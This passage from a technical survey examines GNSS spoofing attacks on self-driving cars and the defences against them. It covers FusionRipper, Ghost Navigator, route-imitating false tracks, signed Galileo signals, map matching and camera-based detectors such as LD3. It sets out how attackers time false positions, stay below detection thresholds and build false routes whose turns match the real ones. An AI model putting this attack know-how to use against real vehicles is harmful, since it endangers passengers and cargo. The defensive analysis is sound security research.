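Combining GPS with lidar mostly protects the position estimate from false GPS readings. Researchers searched for the most damaging false GPS positions in each ten-second stretch of a real drive. In 76% of the stretches, even these could not move the estimate by 0.9 metres, which would be enough to push a car off a local road. Between each GPS fix and the next, five lidar readings pulled the estimate back. On an artificial drive with no sensor noise, the largest error was under 8 centimetres.

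In 14% of the stretches, however, the error exceeded 2 metres and grew exponentially. This tended to happen when the filter's estimate and the lidar match were both unusually uncertain. The filter then gives GPS more weight, and its estimate moves toward the false position. Because the filter computes the lidar residual against this corrupted estimate, the correct lidar reading looks like an outlier. The chi-squared test discards it, leaving nothing to correct the estimate.

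FusionRipper, the attack in *Drift with Devil*, exploits these uncertain periods. The researchers ran it on six recordings of real drives and allowed each attack up to two minutes. With the best settings for each recording, it produced an error large enough to drive the car off the road from at least 97% of starting points, and one large enough to put it in the oncoming lane from at least 91.3%. It took less than 35 seconds on average. These success rates are inflated because the best settings were chosen with hindsight. When the researchers had to choose settings from other drives, the rates were 84.2% for leaving the road and 80.7% for entering the oncoming lane.

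Nobody broadcast a false signal in these tests. For five of the six recordings, the researchers also had no map that Apollo's lidar matching could use, so they assumed the lidar always gave the correct position. This assumption should have made the attack harder, since lidar errors are among the things it exploits.

Apollo steers by its estimated position, so when the estimate drifts to the right, the car moves to the left to compensate. In a full simulation, it hit a barrier or a stop sign. A crash after half a minute does not divert the car onto another route, so FusionRipper as tested is an attack on lane keeping. It matters for route integrity because it shows that a fused position is not necessarily trustworthy. The attack still succeeded more than 91% of the time on average when the required error was 10 metres, about the distance between two branches of a narrow fork. An end-to-end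 model that keeps its lane by camera might stay on the road under such an error and follow a displaced target point into the wrong branch, although the researchers did not test one.

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues found in *The Ghost Navigator* (2025) that a filter of this type gives GPS more weight when the car accelerates, and that false positions cause larger errors at higher speeds. They timed their attack to such moments and compared it with FusionRipper on data from Apollo, with large simulated errors in the false signal.

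| | Ghost Navigator | FusionRipper |
|---|---|---|
| Error large enough to leave the road | 82.0% | 59.5% |
| Average time needed | 16.6 s | 20.2 s |
| Error large enough to enter the oncoming lane | 73.5% | 45.5% |
| Average time needed | 21.8 s | 24.5 s |

Zhang and colleagues also tried the attack on a real vehicle running Apollo, on a closed road at up to 4 metres per second (about 14 kilometres per hour), and the vehicle struck the kerb. They fed the false positions directly into the software instead of transmitting them, so the test covered the vehicle's reaction to false positions but not the difficulty of taking over its receiver.

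Defenders should therefore test alarm thresholds on starts and turns as well as on steady driving. Zhang and colleagues doubt that watching the filter's internal state would be enough, because a gradual attack changes it only a little at a time. They suggest comparing the lidar and GPS positions directly. This avoids the weakness that FusionRipper exploits, in which a corrupted estimate decides which sensor is the outlier. The comparison shows only that the two positions disagree, so the car needs another source of information to determine which is right, such as the camera-based lane detection that Shen, Luo and colleagues use to correct the position in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*.

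It is unclear whether an accumulating monitor would detect FusionRipper. *Drift with Devil* assumes that the spoofer knows the victim's position to within about 6 centimetres, more than ten times the 4-millimetre error that revealed spoofers in the aircraft simulation. This suggests that such a monitor might work if the car's GNSS measurements were about as precise as those in the simulation. *Drift with Devil* leaves tests of newer detection methods to future work.

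### Signed satellite signals

All these checks look for the effects of a counterfeit signal, but a receiver can reject the counterfeit itself if the genuine signals are signed. Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has provided free signatures since July 2025, according to *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* from EUSPA, the EU agency that runs the service.

Each Galileo satellite broadcasts a message with its orbit and clock data, which a receiver needs to work out its own position. With OSNMA, the satellites also send a short code computed from the message with a secret key, and release the key a little later. The receiver uses the released key to recompute the code, and checks the key against stored public information. A forger cannot produce the right code in time, because the key is still secret when the message goes out. The receiver's clock must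 be roughly right, or a forger could pass off an old key as a current one. Simon (2026) notes in *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* that the receiver has no secret keys to store but must protect the public information from tampering.

OSNMA authenticates the contents of a satellite's message but not the signal's arrival time, which the receiver uses to calculate its distance from the satellite. An attacker can therefore record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay, so that the receiver calculates a false position even though the signatures are valid. A further Galileo service will authenticate the distance measurement too, but the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes that service's critical elements as still going through qualification.

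Galileo's signatures also do not yet cover GPS data. A receiver that combines the two systems gets signatures for only some of its satellites and must either ignore the rest or accept unsigned data. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) announces plans to authenticate GPS data through Galileo. For now, the European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) rules out using OSNMA where human safety depends on it, unless certified or legally approved systems complement it. A car maker could still use it as one input to a route check, but not as the sole basis for steering.

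Aldeen and colleagues write that the vast majority of self-driving vehicles in service have older hardware that cannot process the signatures, though they give no count. But EUSPA says that software updates can make existing receivers compatible. Receivers with OSNMA are already on sale for cars, according to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing*.

Lorries are further ahead because of EU law. Vehicles that must carry a smart tachograph, which records drivers' hours, need a version with OSNMA if they entered service after 24 December 2025. EUSPA expects almost all heavy goods vehicles in Europe to have this version by 2028. The signed position in the tachograph protects the record of the journey, but it protects the route only if the driving agent or a route monitor also uses it.

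### When GNSS and motion agree

None of these checks detects a purely visual hijack such as JackZebra, in which GNSS and the motion sensors both correctly record the wrong turn. The residual has the same distribution as on any ordinary trip, so a lower threshold or a longer sum would only produce more false alarms. Signed signals would confirm that the car's GNSS position is correct, but the car has to compare that position with its route on a map to detect that it has gone the wrong way.

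## Checking the journey against the map

A car with a map can work out where it is without satellites. According to *Transforming Speed Sequences into Road Rays on the Map with Elastic Pathing* (2017), the first car navigation system, from Etak in 1985, combined a stored map with motion sensors and a compass. The same combination can test a GNSS position. The motion sensors record the shape of the drive, the map shows which streets have that shape, and a GNSS position on any other street is suspect.

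### How a map limits drift

Software gets a position from an accelerometer by adding up the readings twice, so a constant sensor error causes a position error that grows with the square of the time. Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir (2019), in *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, calculate that even with a navigation-grade sensor, the estimated position could be off by 1.59 kilometres after an hour. An aircraft could be anywhere within that distance of the estimate, but a car is almost always on a road, which rules out most of the area.

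Map matching uses this restriction. The software treats the map as a graph of road segments joined at junctions, and looks for a series of segments whose lengths, bends and turn angles fit the sensor readings. Suppose the wheel sensors measure 480 metres since the last junction, and the gyroscope then records a right turn of 88 degrees. If the map has right turns at 400 and 500 metres, the car has probably taken the second. The software can move its position estimate to that junction, which removes the error built up along the street. The match also suggests that the wheel sensors read about 4% low.

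Cheng and Song (2020), in *Graph-based Proprioceptive Localization Using a Discrete Heading-Length Feature Sequence Matching Approach*, estimate the wheel error from all the straight segments driven since the system first located the car:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k d_k}{\sum_k \hat{d}_k},$$

where $d_k$ is the length of segment $k$ on the map and $\hat{d}_k$ is the measured length. In three drives around College Station, Texas, $s$ lay between 1.09 and 1.15, so the car's speed readings were roughly 10% too low. The system still worked. Each turn brought the position error below 5 metres, and the error then grew slowly until the next turn.

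Their system doesn't need a starting position. Over seven drives, it found a unique match after an average of 3.1 straight segments, while an earlier version that used only compass headings needed 6.3. But the maps covered only 3 to 5 square kilometres, and for four of the drives the compass readings came from accurate GPS data, so the system might do worse with a real compass.

Speed and steering angle can replace the gyroscope. Bianchi, Brighente and colleagues (2024), in *Your Car Tells Me Where You Drove*, treat the car as a bicycle, whose rate of turn is

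$$\omega = \frac{v\tan\delta}{L},$$

where $v$ is the speed, $\delta$ the angle of the front wheels and $L$ the distance between the axles. They fitted the resulting track to a street map every three seconds. Given the starting point and heading, they reconstructed 41 real drives with an average accuracy of 95%. They present this as a threat to drivers' privacy, but a defender could use the same method. They picked the settings with the best average accuracy, apparently on the same drives, so the figure may be a little high.

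Speed alone is much less useful. *Elastic Pathing* (2014) points out that a car may brake and then accelerate because it turned or because the car in front did. One wrong guess can cause an error as long as the whole trip.

Map matching can also correct large errors in motion estimates. Caballero, Garcia-Fidalgo and colleagues (2026), in *Odometer-Agnostic Drift Correction Using OpenStreetMap Lane Geometry*, aligned recent stretches of a car's estimated track with lanes from OpenStreetMap, a free street map. On one set of recordings, this cut the average error of a lidar-based estimate from 334 metres to 19.

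A security check has to do this matching without GNSS. If a spoofer moves the false position along real streets, the GNSS track will fit the map perfectly, so the car should first match its own motion to the map and then compare the resulting streets with those on the GNSS track. Like the residual test, the match needs a true starting position. Caballero and colleagues took theirs from GPS, as did *Robust Vehicle Localization and Tracking in Rain using Street Maps* (2024).

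*A Location Validation Technique to Mitigate GPS Spoofing Attacks* (2024) describes a simpler check, in which a fleet operator raises an alarm if a vehicle's reported positions are further apart than it could have driven in the time between them. This catches a large jump in position, but not a false track that moves at ordinary speed.

### When two journeys look alike

Suppose a car in a city of square 100-metre blocks drives three blocks north, turns right for two blocks, then turns left for one. A monitor receives the three distances and two turns. How many other journeys from the same corner would fit those readings?

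Many journeys fit the readings from phone sensors. Narain and colleagues found such large errors in distances calculated from phone accelerometers that they allowed the true distance to be 0.2 to 3.3 times the calculated one. The three-block stretch could then be one to nine blocks long, the two-block stretch one to six, and the last block one to three, which gives 162 possible journeys. If the car's initial direction is unknown, each of them could also have started east, south or west.

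| What the monitor knows | Journeys that fit | Places where they end |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-grade distances, starting direction unknown | 648 | 264 |
| Phone-grade distances, starting direction known | 162 | 66 |
| Distances within 10%, starting direction unknown | 4 | 4 |
| Distances within 10%, starting direction known | 1 | 1 |

The counts include the true journey and assume an infinite grid. In the first row, a car whose planned route was 600 metres long could end up 1.8 kilometres from its destination.

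Accurate distances don't help if the starting point is false, because all the corners of a perfect grid look the same to motion sensors.

On an irregular street plan, the angles of the turns also help tell journeys apart. Suppose the right turn is 70 degrees and the left turn 110, and other turns in the town are spread evenly between 30 and 150 degrees. If the monitor accepts an error of 5.5 degrees either way, a random turn matches about 9% of the time, and two random turns both match about 0.8% of the time. Of the 648 journeys in the first row, about five would remain, and bends in the streets would eliminate more.

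Real road networks show the same contrast. *Path Shapes* (Funke and Storandt, 2011) measured how far random shortest routes ran before their shapes became unique on the map. With an angle tolerance of 5 degrees, the average was 575 metres in Massachusetts, which has many grid-like areas, and 274 metres in Germany. With a looser comparison, the averages were 3.1 kilometres in Massachusetts and 684 metres in Germany. Routes became unique sooner in Germany even though its network had more than 60 times as many points, which could have produced more duplicates. Funke and Storandt suggest that Germany's less planned layout explains the result. However, they compared each route only with other shortest routes, and a hijacker may take a longer one.

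### Taking another route under surveillance

Zeng and colleagues proposed inertial sensors as a defence against their own spoofing attack on drivers. Narain and colleagues later tested how well such sensors protect against an attacker who knows about them. They imagined a driver carrying valuable cargo in a lorry with a tamper-proof tracking device, such as a trusted phone, that sends GPS and inertial readings to a monitoring centre. The driver wants to go somewhere else while the device reports an ordinary trip.

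The driver can't change the turns that the gyroscope records, so he needs a false GPS track with matching turns. Narain and colleagues' software looked for up to 100 plausible routes to the assigned destination, none more than 20% longer than the quickest one. For each of these, it searched for real routes from the same start with a similar shape. At every junction $k$, a pair of routes had to satisfy

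$$|\theta_k-\theta'_k|\le 5.5^\circ,\qquad 0.2\,d_k\le d'_k\le 3.3\,d_k,$$

where $\theta_k$ and $d_k$ are the turn angle and the distance from the previous junction on the reported route, and $\theta'_k$ and $d'_k$ are those on the real one. The bends between junctions also had to agree to within 2.8 degrees. A phone's compass might have exposed a change of direction, but the researchers showed that someone in the vehicle can falsify it with a magnetic field.

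The tolerances came from about 140 drives around Boston with four models of phone. They are too tight to serve as alarm limits, because a quarter of the turn errors on those drives exceeded 5.5 degrees. If the errors were independent, an honest driver making ten turns would stay within the limit only about 6% of the time. A real monitoring centre would have to accept larger errors, which would give a dishonest driver more routes to choose from.

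The researchers simulated 1,000 trips in each of ten places: Atlanta, Beijing, Boston, Chicago, Frankfurt, Houston, London, Manhattan, Paris and San Francisco. Each trip ran from a random home to a random workplace and was 1 to 21 kilometres long. In Chicago and Manhattan, the driver could end more than 40% of the trips at least 15 kilometres from the assigned destination without detection. In Beijing, the largest detour ended about 40 kilometres away.

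The figures for less regular cities are less certain because the paper and its slides differ. In the paper, at least 10% of trips in every city could be diverted up to 30 kilometres from the destination. In their slides, Narain and colleagues report that about 10% of trips outside the grid-like cities could be diverted more than 10 kilometres, a much weaker result.

These distances are to the farthest place the driver could reach, which may be of no use to him. The researchers therefore also drew a circle around each starting point, with the assigned destination on its edge, and measured how much of the land inside lay within a 100-metre walk of a reachable place. This share averaged more than 30% in Chicago and Manhattan and exceeded 60% for many trips there. For the most resistant cities, the paper gives about 20%, but its example of a 20-kilometre trip works out at 10%, and the slides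 give just over 8% for trips of around 10 kilometres. At any of these figures, a thief who needed to reach one particular warehouse would usually fail.

Chicago and Manhattan did badly because so many of their streets are straight and meet at right angles. *Urban Spatial Order* (2018) scores street networks from 0, for streets running evenly in all directions, to 1, for a single perfect grid. Chicago scores 0.90, Manhattan 0.67 and London 0.015. About half of Chicago's junctions are four-way, compared with 7% of London's, so a driver in Chicago also has more chances to turn.

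But the score alone doesn't determine how resistant a city is. Atlanta's score of 0.32 is about twenty times London's, yet Narain and colleagues list it with London and Frankfurt among the more resistant cities. The score measures only the compass directions of streets. Atlanta's streets wind more than Chicago's, and only 15% of its junctions are four-way, which probably makes its routes harder to imitate.

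Narain and colleagues also made ten real drives near their university in Boston. For each, they chose the matching route that ended farthest from the reported destination, between 0.7 and 2.1 kilometres away. Their equipment adjusted the false position to the car's progress through traffic, and the phone never lost its GPS signal. Sensor errors on these drives looked much like those on the earlier drives without a false signal. The false signal reached the phone's receiver by cable, so the drives didn't test a takeover by radio. The researchers compared the recordings afterwards instead of running a live alarm.

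### What changes in a robotaxi

Narain and colleagues' driver could choose both the real route and the false one, and then make every turn at the right moment. Someone spoofing a robotaxi from outside has no such accomplice and has to get the driving agent to make those turns. If the car accepts only one authorised route, the attacker also has only that route to imitate, instead of 100. Falsifying the compass as the researchers did requires access to the cabin.

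Wheel sensors would make the largest difference. They measure distance directly, so their error doesn't grow with the square of the time as an accelerometer's does. In the grid example, they leave only one possible journey if the starting point and direction are known. Waltereit, Matkovic and colleagues (2023), in *Die Privatsphäre dreht am Rad*, report that the speeds of a car's four wheels reliably reveal its location. *Path Shapes* reports that odometer readings for a route of more than 800 kilometres, which one author drives regularly, differ by less than a few hundred metres, or roughly 0.05%. This evidence is anecdotal and shows that the odometer is consistent, not that it is accurate. But a map match can correct a steady error, as it did in College Station.

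A 1% error in measured distance grows to half a 100-metre block after 5 kilometres without a turn, and a 10% error does so after 500 metres. A spoofer would have the best chance on a long, straight road with many similar side streets, where the car has had no recent turn to correct its distance. Narain and colleagues didn't simulate wheel sensors, so it isn't known how much these would limit their detours. Judging by these figures, most would probably disappear, because the attack depends heavily on stretching and shrinking distances.

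All of this concerns spoofing, but to detect a camera hijack such as JackZebra, the car has to check the streets it has matched on the map against its authorised route.

### Better sensors or a more distinctive route

Narain and colleagues simulated two defences. One used better inertial sensors, with tolerances of 1.4 degrees for turns, 0.2 degrees for bends and 0.6 to 1.6 times the reported distance. Far fewer trips then allowed a detour of more than 5 kilometres. They estimate that sensors of this quality would be aviation or military grade, cost several thousand dollars and use at least 5 watts. A driver could also add noise by accelerating hard or swerving between lanes.

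These drawbacks matter less for a robotaxi than for an ankle monitor, and 5 watts is negligible in a car. But the improved distance estimates are still so poor that a reported 300 metres could be two, three or four blocks. Even the uncorrected speed readings in College Station, which were off by about 10%, would have been accurate enough to tell which. A car maker should probably use the wheel sensors already in its cars before buying a military accelerometer.

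The other defence was to choose routes that are hard to imitate. The software reversed its scoring to favour unusual bends and turn angles, produced 100 candidate routes and picked the one with the fewest imitations. In Manhattan, such a route might use Broadway, which cuts diagonally across the grid. According to Narain and colleagues, this restricted the attacker more than better sensors did and needed no new hardware. The operator also gets a list of the remaining imitations before departure and could add a check where they split from the true route.

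Choosing a distinctive route makes the trip longer. The search allowed routes up to 20% longer than the quickest one, but the researchers don't report how much longer the chosen routes were. Passengers may not accept a detour for protection against a rare attack, though a company moving cash might. Choosing routes by a fixed rule also makes them predictable, which could help a thief plan an ordinary ambush. In a suburb with a regular street layout, there may be no distinctive street to use.

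### When the map is wrong

Errors in a map limit how accurate a check against it can be. Cheng and Song allow for errors of about 10 metres in each map point. If the errors at the two ends of a street are independent, the street's length is uncertain by about 14 metres. That is 23% of the 61-metre short side of a Manhattan block, far more than the likely error of a wheel sensor. Better odometry would then help little until the map improved.

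A rough map can make a good estimate worse. On one short recording, Caballero and colleagues' correction increased the average error from 0.38 to 1.10 metres. That increase hardly matters for route integrity, but two other weaknesses do. The correction barely helped on a motorway recording, because long straight roads with parallel lanes give the software little to match. The software also ignores height, so it can't reliably tell a bridge from the road beneath if both run in the same direction.

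New roads and closures cause false alarms. If a car drives along a road that opened last week, an old map won't show it. The software should then report that it has no match instead of placing the car on the nearest street. Caballero and colleagues' method rejects a correction if fewer than half of the recent positions have a matching lane, or if the average mismatch is too large. A navigation system can reasonably discard a failed match and try again, but a security monitor should record it, because repeated failures may mean that the position is false.

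When a road is closed, the map still shows it, but the car can't use it. An operator could approve a detour before the car takes it, so that the monitor doesn't treat it as a wrong turn. But an attacker could then change the authorised route itself by falsely reporting a closure or a traffic jam. The car would follow the new route, and GNSS, motion sensors and map would all agree. *Road Traffic Poisoning of Navigation Apps* (2020) covers false traffic data. A cautious operator would want a second source for a closure before accepting a large detour.

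The map file also needs protection, because someone who can move a junction or add a street can make a false track fit the map. A digital signature lets the car check that nobody has altered the file since the supplier signed it, and a version number stops an attacker from reinstalling an old map that still has a valid signature. Neither helps if the supplier signs false data, a particular concern with maps that the public can edit. The supplier could hold back changes to junctions until several vehicles have driven them. The monitor could also use a different supplier's map from the route planner's, because if both used the same falsified map, their results would match.

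## Checking position and manoeuvres against the camera

The two drivers who noticed the false position in Zeng and colleagues' experiment compared the map with the view outside. Researchers have automated this comparison using a self-driving car's cameras. Their checks use the car's place in its lane, its turns or the appearance of the street, and they tested all of these against false satellite positions. A check that only compares the camera view with the reported position would miss a JackZebra hijack, because the reported position is true.

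### Position within the lane

Shen and colleagues designed a check called LD3 to detect FusionRipper, the spoofing attack that pushes a car's fused position sideways. LD3 measures the car's distance from the middle of its lane in two ways. In one, software looks up the fused position on a detailed map and finds the nearest lane centreline. In the other, a lane detector finds the painted lines in the camera image. If the lane is $w$ metres wide on the map and the left-hand line is $d$ metres from the middle of the car, the car's offset to the left of the centreline is

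$$D = \frac{w}{2} - d.$$

In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car 1.35 metres from the left-hand line is 0.4 metres left of centre. Where a lane splits or merges, the detector may miss one line or detect the wrong one. LD3 uses the nearer line because a wrongly detected line is usually the farther one.

The residual $r_i$ is the difference between the two offsets at reading $i$. The software adds up the residuals, subtracts an allowance $b$ for ordinary error each time, and never lets the total fall below zero:

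$$S_i = \max(0,\; S_{i-1} + |r_i| - b).$$

An alarm sounds when $S_i$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, which Shen and colleagues set at 0.1 metres. They set $b$ at 0.6 metres because the two offsets always differed by less than that in normal driving. A residual of 0.45 metres leaves the sum at zero. A steady residual of 0.65 metres adds 0.05 metres with each reading, so the third reading sets off the alarm, after about 0.15 seconds at 20 readings per second.

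This method detects slow drift better than a comparison with motion sensors does, because painted lines don't move and every camera image gives a fresh measurement. A false sideways shift of 0.65 metres sets off the alarm whether it took ten seconds or ten minutes to build up.

The camera would add less if the fused position already depended on the painted lines, since worn markings could then corrupt both measurements. To test this, Shen and colleagues erased the lines from recorded lidar scans in one version and moved them half a lane sideways in another. The position error of Apollo's lidar matching stayed at about 6 centimetres in every case. The matching probably relies on other features, such as buildings and roadside layout.

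### How well the lane check worked

Shen and colleagues ran FusionRipper on four recorded drives, two on local roads and two on highways, starting the attack at many different moments. LD3 detected all 562 attacks before the car would have touched a lane line, and it raised no false alarms on the clean recordings. The attacks come from only four drives, which limits their variety, and the researchers chose the thresholds on the same recordings.

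In new data from a 25-kilometre night drive with different camera equipment, LD3 detected the false shift in all 98 attacked segments and raised no alarm in the 98 clean ones. This is encouraging, but the drive was too short to establish the false alarm rate, which could still plausibly be as high as one every 8 kilometres.

The reported speed of detection is probably too high. On the recorded drives, the alarm sounded at an average position error of less than 0.5 metres, and in one example at 0.36 metres, although a residual below 0.6 metres should add nothing to the sum. Shen and colleagues probably counted the error twice. They shifted the fused position to one side and, to represent the car's steering response, shifted the camera's measurement equally far to the other. But if a fused position is 0.36 metres too far right, the two offsets differ by 0.36 metres however the car steers. On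 the road, the alarm would therefore sound at 0.6 to 0.7 metres, about where a car begins to touch the line. The later alarm matters for lane keeping but hardly at all for route integrity.

Simulator runs avoid the problem because the car really steered in them. LD3 detected all 40 attacks and raised no alarm in 40 runs without an attack. The researchers also tried it successfully on a car-sized vehicle in a car park, at up to 4 metres per second. However, the lane lines came from the map and the vehicle's true position instead of a camera, so the test provides little evidence about lane detection. In all these experiments, the researchers altered the position data in software instead of broadcasting a false signal.

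For comparison, Shen and colleagues adapted SAVIOR, a detector designed for drones and small ground robots. SAVIOR predicts a vehicle's position from its steering and throttle commands and compares the prediction with GPS. On the four drives it did only slightly better than guessing. On a local road with many turns, the position predicted by the equations of motion was off by an average of 1.08 metres after one second, while the attack needed a shift of only 1.3 metres. A drone attack may aim for a shift of about 50 metres, which is much easier to detect. However, SAVIOR also did poorly on a second set of recordings with much more aggressive spoofing.

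This result doesn't count against checks that use motion sensors. SAVIOR calculates how a car should respond to its controls, which depends on tyre grip, wind and road slope. Wheel sensors and gyroscopes measure how the car actually moved. A wheel sensor with a 1% error would be off by about 10 centimetres after one second at 10 metres per second.

Shen and colleagues also considered an adaptive attack by someone who knows the thresholds and can control the fused position exactly. If the lane detector makes no errors, this attacker can shift the position by up to 0.7 metres. An attacker who could also predict the lane detector's errors could shift it by 0.82 to 0.99 metres by exploiting an average error, or by 1.06 to 1.29 metres by waiting for a rare large one. All these shifts are below the 1.3 metres needed to drive off a local road, though the largest is very close.

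These limits overstate what an attacker could sustain without being detected. A residual of 0.7 metres brings the sum exactly to its threshold, and a second such reading sets off the alarm. To stay hidden for longer than a twentieth of a second, the attacker would have to keep the residual at or below 0.6 metres.

An attacker could instead target the lane detector with a pattern on the road. LD3 doesn't use the camera's measurement to steer until an alarm goes off, so the pattern could set off a false alarm but couldn't divert the car before then. Shen and colleagues left attacks that deceive both the camera and the position estimate for future work.

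### Centred in a lane on the wrong street

LD3 can't detect a wrong turn if the car stays in its lane, because the calculation uses the distance to the nearest centreline regardless of which street that centreline belongs to. Suppose a car is in the middle of a lane on one street, while a spoofer places it in the middle of a lane on another street 300 metres away. Both offsets are zero, so the residual is zero. The result is the same if the false position is 300 metres further along the same road.

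A slow sideways drift toward a parallel street would set off the alarm before the false position left its lane. But LD3 can't detect a shift along the road, which could make the false position reach a junction earlier or later than the car does. The car and the false position could then turn into different streets, and each would be centred in a lane again.

LD3 is switched off at junctions because there are usually no lane lines to measure. The software uses the map to locate these gaps in the markings. Shen and colleagues argue that the gaps matter little against FusionRipper, since the attacker has to wait until the fused position is uncertain and can't choose where that happens. Only 15 of 1,813 attacks reached their goal on a stretch without markings.

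Zhang and colleagues found that fused positions are more vulnerable during acceleration, which weakens this argument because cars often accelerate at junctions, from a standstill or out of a turn. Even so, a sideways error that began in a junction would usually still be growing on the far side, where LD3 starts working again. A car travelling at 10 metres per second crosses a 30-metre junction in 3 seconds, whereas the fast attack that Shen and colleagues replayed on their night drive took 10 seconds to shift the position by 2 metres.

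Stop lines and pedestrian crossings could replace lane lines at junctions, but Shen and colleagues don't know how common these markings are or how reliably software would recognise them. These markings would also only improve the estimate of the car's position in the junction, and a car can cross the stop line in the right place and still take the wrong exit.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a similar check, based on lane detection and a high-precision map, in *GPS Attack Detection and Mitigation for Safe Autonomous Driving*. After an alarm, their software estimates the position again from several sources. They tested the method in CARLA and on public driving data. Their check also compares sideways positions, so it should have the same difficulty with a false position in the middle of another lane.

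### Comparing the turns

In July 2026, Aldeen and colleagues described a detector that compares the manoeuvres inferred from GNSS with those recorded by the car's other sensors. It uses a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input and produces text. They adapted two such models, LLaVA-Next-Video-7B and NVILA-8B-Video, to label a car as going straight, turning left, turning right or stopped.

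The model receives the last four seconds of video, at three frames per second, and a sentence describing how the car's speed, forward acceleration and rate of turn changed over that time. The researchers wrote the readings as text because the language part of the model processes words, and they gave only the net changes because a full list would have made the input very long.

Without further training, LLaVA labelled 32% of manoeuvres correctly and NVILA 23%. The researchers then trained both on driving in Tokyo, starting with the part of the model that processes images, then the part that reads the sensor changes, and finally the whole model. Accuracy rose to 95% for both on separate recordings from Tuscaloosa, Alabama. This is a good sign that the training carries over to new places, since the roads there look different and traffic keeps to the other side.

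A simpler program works out the turn from GNSS. It matches each position to a road link, which is a stretch of road with its own ID on the map. When the link changes, the program compares the direction of travel before and after. A clockwise change of less than 180 degrees counts as a right turn, and anything larger counts as a left turn. The detector then compares the GNSS turn with the model's labels for the latest eight frames. If at least four match, it accepts the position. Otherwise it reports spoofing.

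The vote gives some protection against single mistakes. LLaVA recognised 92% of left turns. If it labelled each frame correctly with that probability, and its errors were independent, it would get fewer than four frames right in only about one turn in 6,700. But each label uses four seconds of video, most of which is also used for the next label, so one confusing scene could cause several wrong votes.

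A more basic problem is that the GNSS part of the rule has no category for going straight on. Maps usually divide a street into separate links at each junction, so a car that drives straight across also changes links. If its direction changes by 1 degree clockwise, the rule as described records a right turn. The model would correctly label the frames "straight", too few would match the recorded turn, and the detector would report spoofing. A minimum turn angle would probably fix this.

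### What the Tuscaloosa tests measured

Aldeen and colleagues simulated their attacks by editing the coordinates in the Tuscaloosa recordings, without using false radio signals. For a wrong-turn attack, they mirrored the track of a real turn and moved it onto nearby roads, so that GNSS showed a left turn as a right turn or the reverse. In a stop attack, the false position moved while the car stood still. In an overshoot attack, the false position stayed fixed while the car kept driving.

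| Attack | Number tested | Detected with LLaVA | Detected with NVILA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn | 10 turns | 10 | 10 |
| Stop | 20 four-second windows | 20 | 20 |
| Overshoot | 60 four-second windows | 56 | 53 |

Ten turns are a very small sample. A detector that caught only three-quarters of such attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching all ten. The attacks were also easy to detect, because a mirrored turn is as different as possible from the real one.

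It isn't clear that these tasks need a camera. A gyroscope can distinguish a left turn from a right turn. When Aldeen and colleagues were choosing which sensor readings to use, they trained a small network on speed, acceleration and rotation alone. It recognised manoeuvres with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrong labels) of 96%. That score probably comes from the Tokyo data, so it isn't directly comparable with the 95% from Tuscaloosa. Without video, the accuracy of the two large models fell to 86% and 82%, so those models benefit from images, but a simpler model might not need them.

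The vision-language model has an even smaller role in detecting stop and overshoot attacks. Software first compares the speed implied by GNSS with the speed from the wheels, and it calls the model only if the two continue to differ. The model can then confirm or cancel the alarm. In most of the missed overshoot attacks, the model wrongly labelled a moving car as stopped, although the wheel sensors had measured its speed correctly.

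A second check could still be useful if it prevented many false alarms, but Aldeen and colleagues don't report how often the complete detector raised an alarm during normal driving. They give results only for individual manoeuvres. LLaVA recognised 83% of the windows in which the car was going straight, and NVILA recognised 92%. The effect on false alarms depends on how often the model's mistakes coincide with a junction or a disagreement about speed.

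The test car's GNSS receiver was accurate to about 2 centimetres, which may also have kept false alarms down. The detector treats a car as moving if its GNSS speed exceeds 2 metres per second. At three positions per second, a jump of 67 centimetres between positions would exceed that threshold, and reflections from buildings can easily cause a jump of that size in an ordinary receiver. But the 20-metre drift that the researchers typically used in stop attacks would average less than 2 metres per second if it lasted longer than ten seconds.

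Each call to the model took about half a second on average, on a server with a data-centre graphics processor, and the slowest took 1.1 seconds. The models needed 14 and 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. To reduce the load, the system reuses the last label while speed and rate of turn stay steady. This meant calling the model for only 14% of 3,999 predictions, which cut the average time to between 65 and 73 milliseconds. Half a second is quick enough to notice a wrong turn, so the memory and processing power required are a bigger obstacle than the delay. Aldeen and colleagues suggest using a smaller model or a remote server, though a remote server would make the check depend on a network connection.

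### A false route with matching turns

Aldeen and colleagues exclude attacks in which GNSS and the car's other sensors show the same manoeuvres, which is the kind of attack Zeng and colleagues designed. Suppose a car turns right at a crossing, drives two blocks and turns left, while its false position makes the same turns at the same moments on streets half a kilometre away. The model labels the first turn "right", GNSS also shows a right turn, and all eight frames can match. The second turn matches too, so the car passes every test even though GNSS places it half a kilometre from its true position.

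The detector might notice the start of such an attack if the false position jumps to another street while the car is driving straight on, because the road link changes and the detector checks for a turn that the car has not made. But comparing satellite position with wheel-speed readings would catch most such jumps with much less computing. If the false position first moves to another point on the same link, the link does not change, so the detector does not check for a turn.

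The comparison also depends on where the expected turn comes from. At one point, Aldeen and colleagues attribute it to "the GNSS/route planner", which treats the two as one source. They differ in a JackZebra hijack, because GNSS correctly shows the car leaving its planned route. A comparison with the planned route would expose a missed turn, unless the attacker's screen also misled the model. Nobody has tested the detector this way.

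Visual odometry makes a more precise comparison between the camera and GNSS. The software follows corners, edges and other details from one image to the next, and works out how the camera must have moved. Varshosaz, Afary and colleagues (2019), in *Spoofing Detection of Civilian UAVs Using Visual Odometry*, use it to detect spoofing of drones. They compare recent stretches of the path from the camera with the same stretches from GPS, using three measures of difference. One is based on the sum of the distances between the two paths. In its simplest form, such a sum is

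$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left\lVert (p_i - p_1) - (q_i - q_1) \right\rVert,$$

where $p_i$ is the GPS position and $q_i$ the position from the camera at step $i$. Subtracting the first position is necessary because visual odometry gives movement from a starting point and not a location on the map.

The subtraction also means the method can't detect a false route that has the same shape as the real one but follows different streets. If a spoofer adds the same displacement to every GPS position, the displacement cancels out and $E$ doesn't change. The check can still detect a track with the wrong shape, including small differences that a label such as "turning left" would hide.

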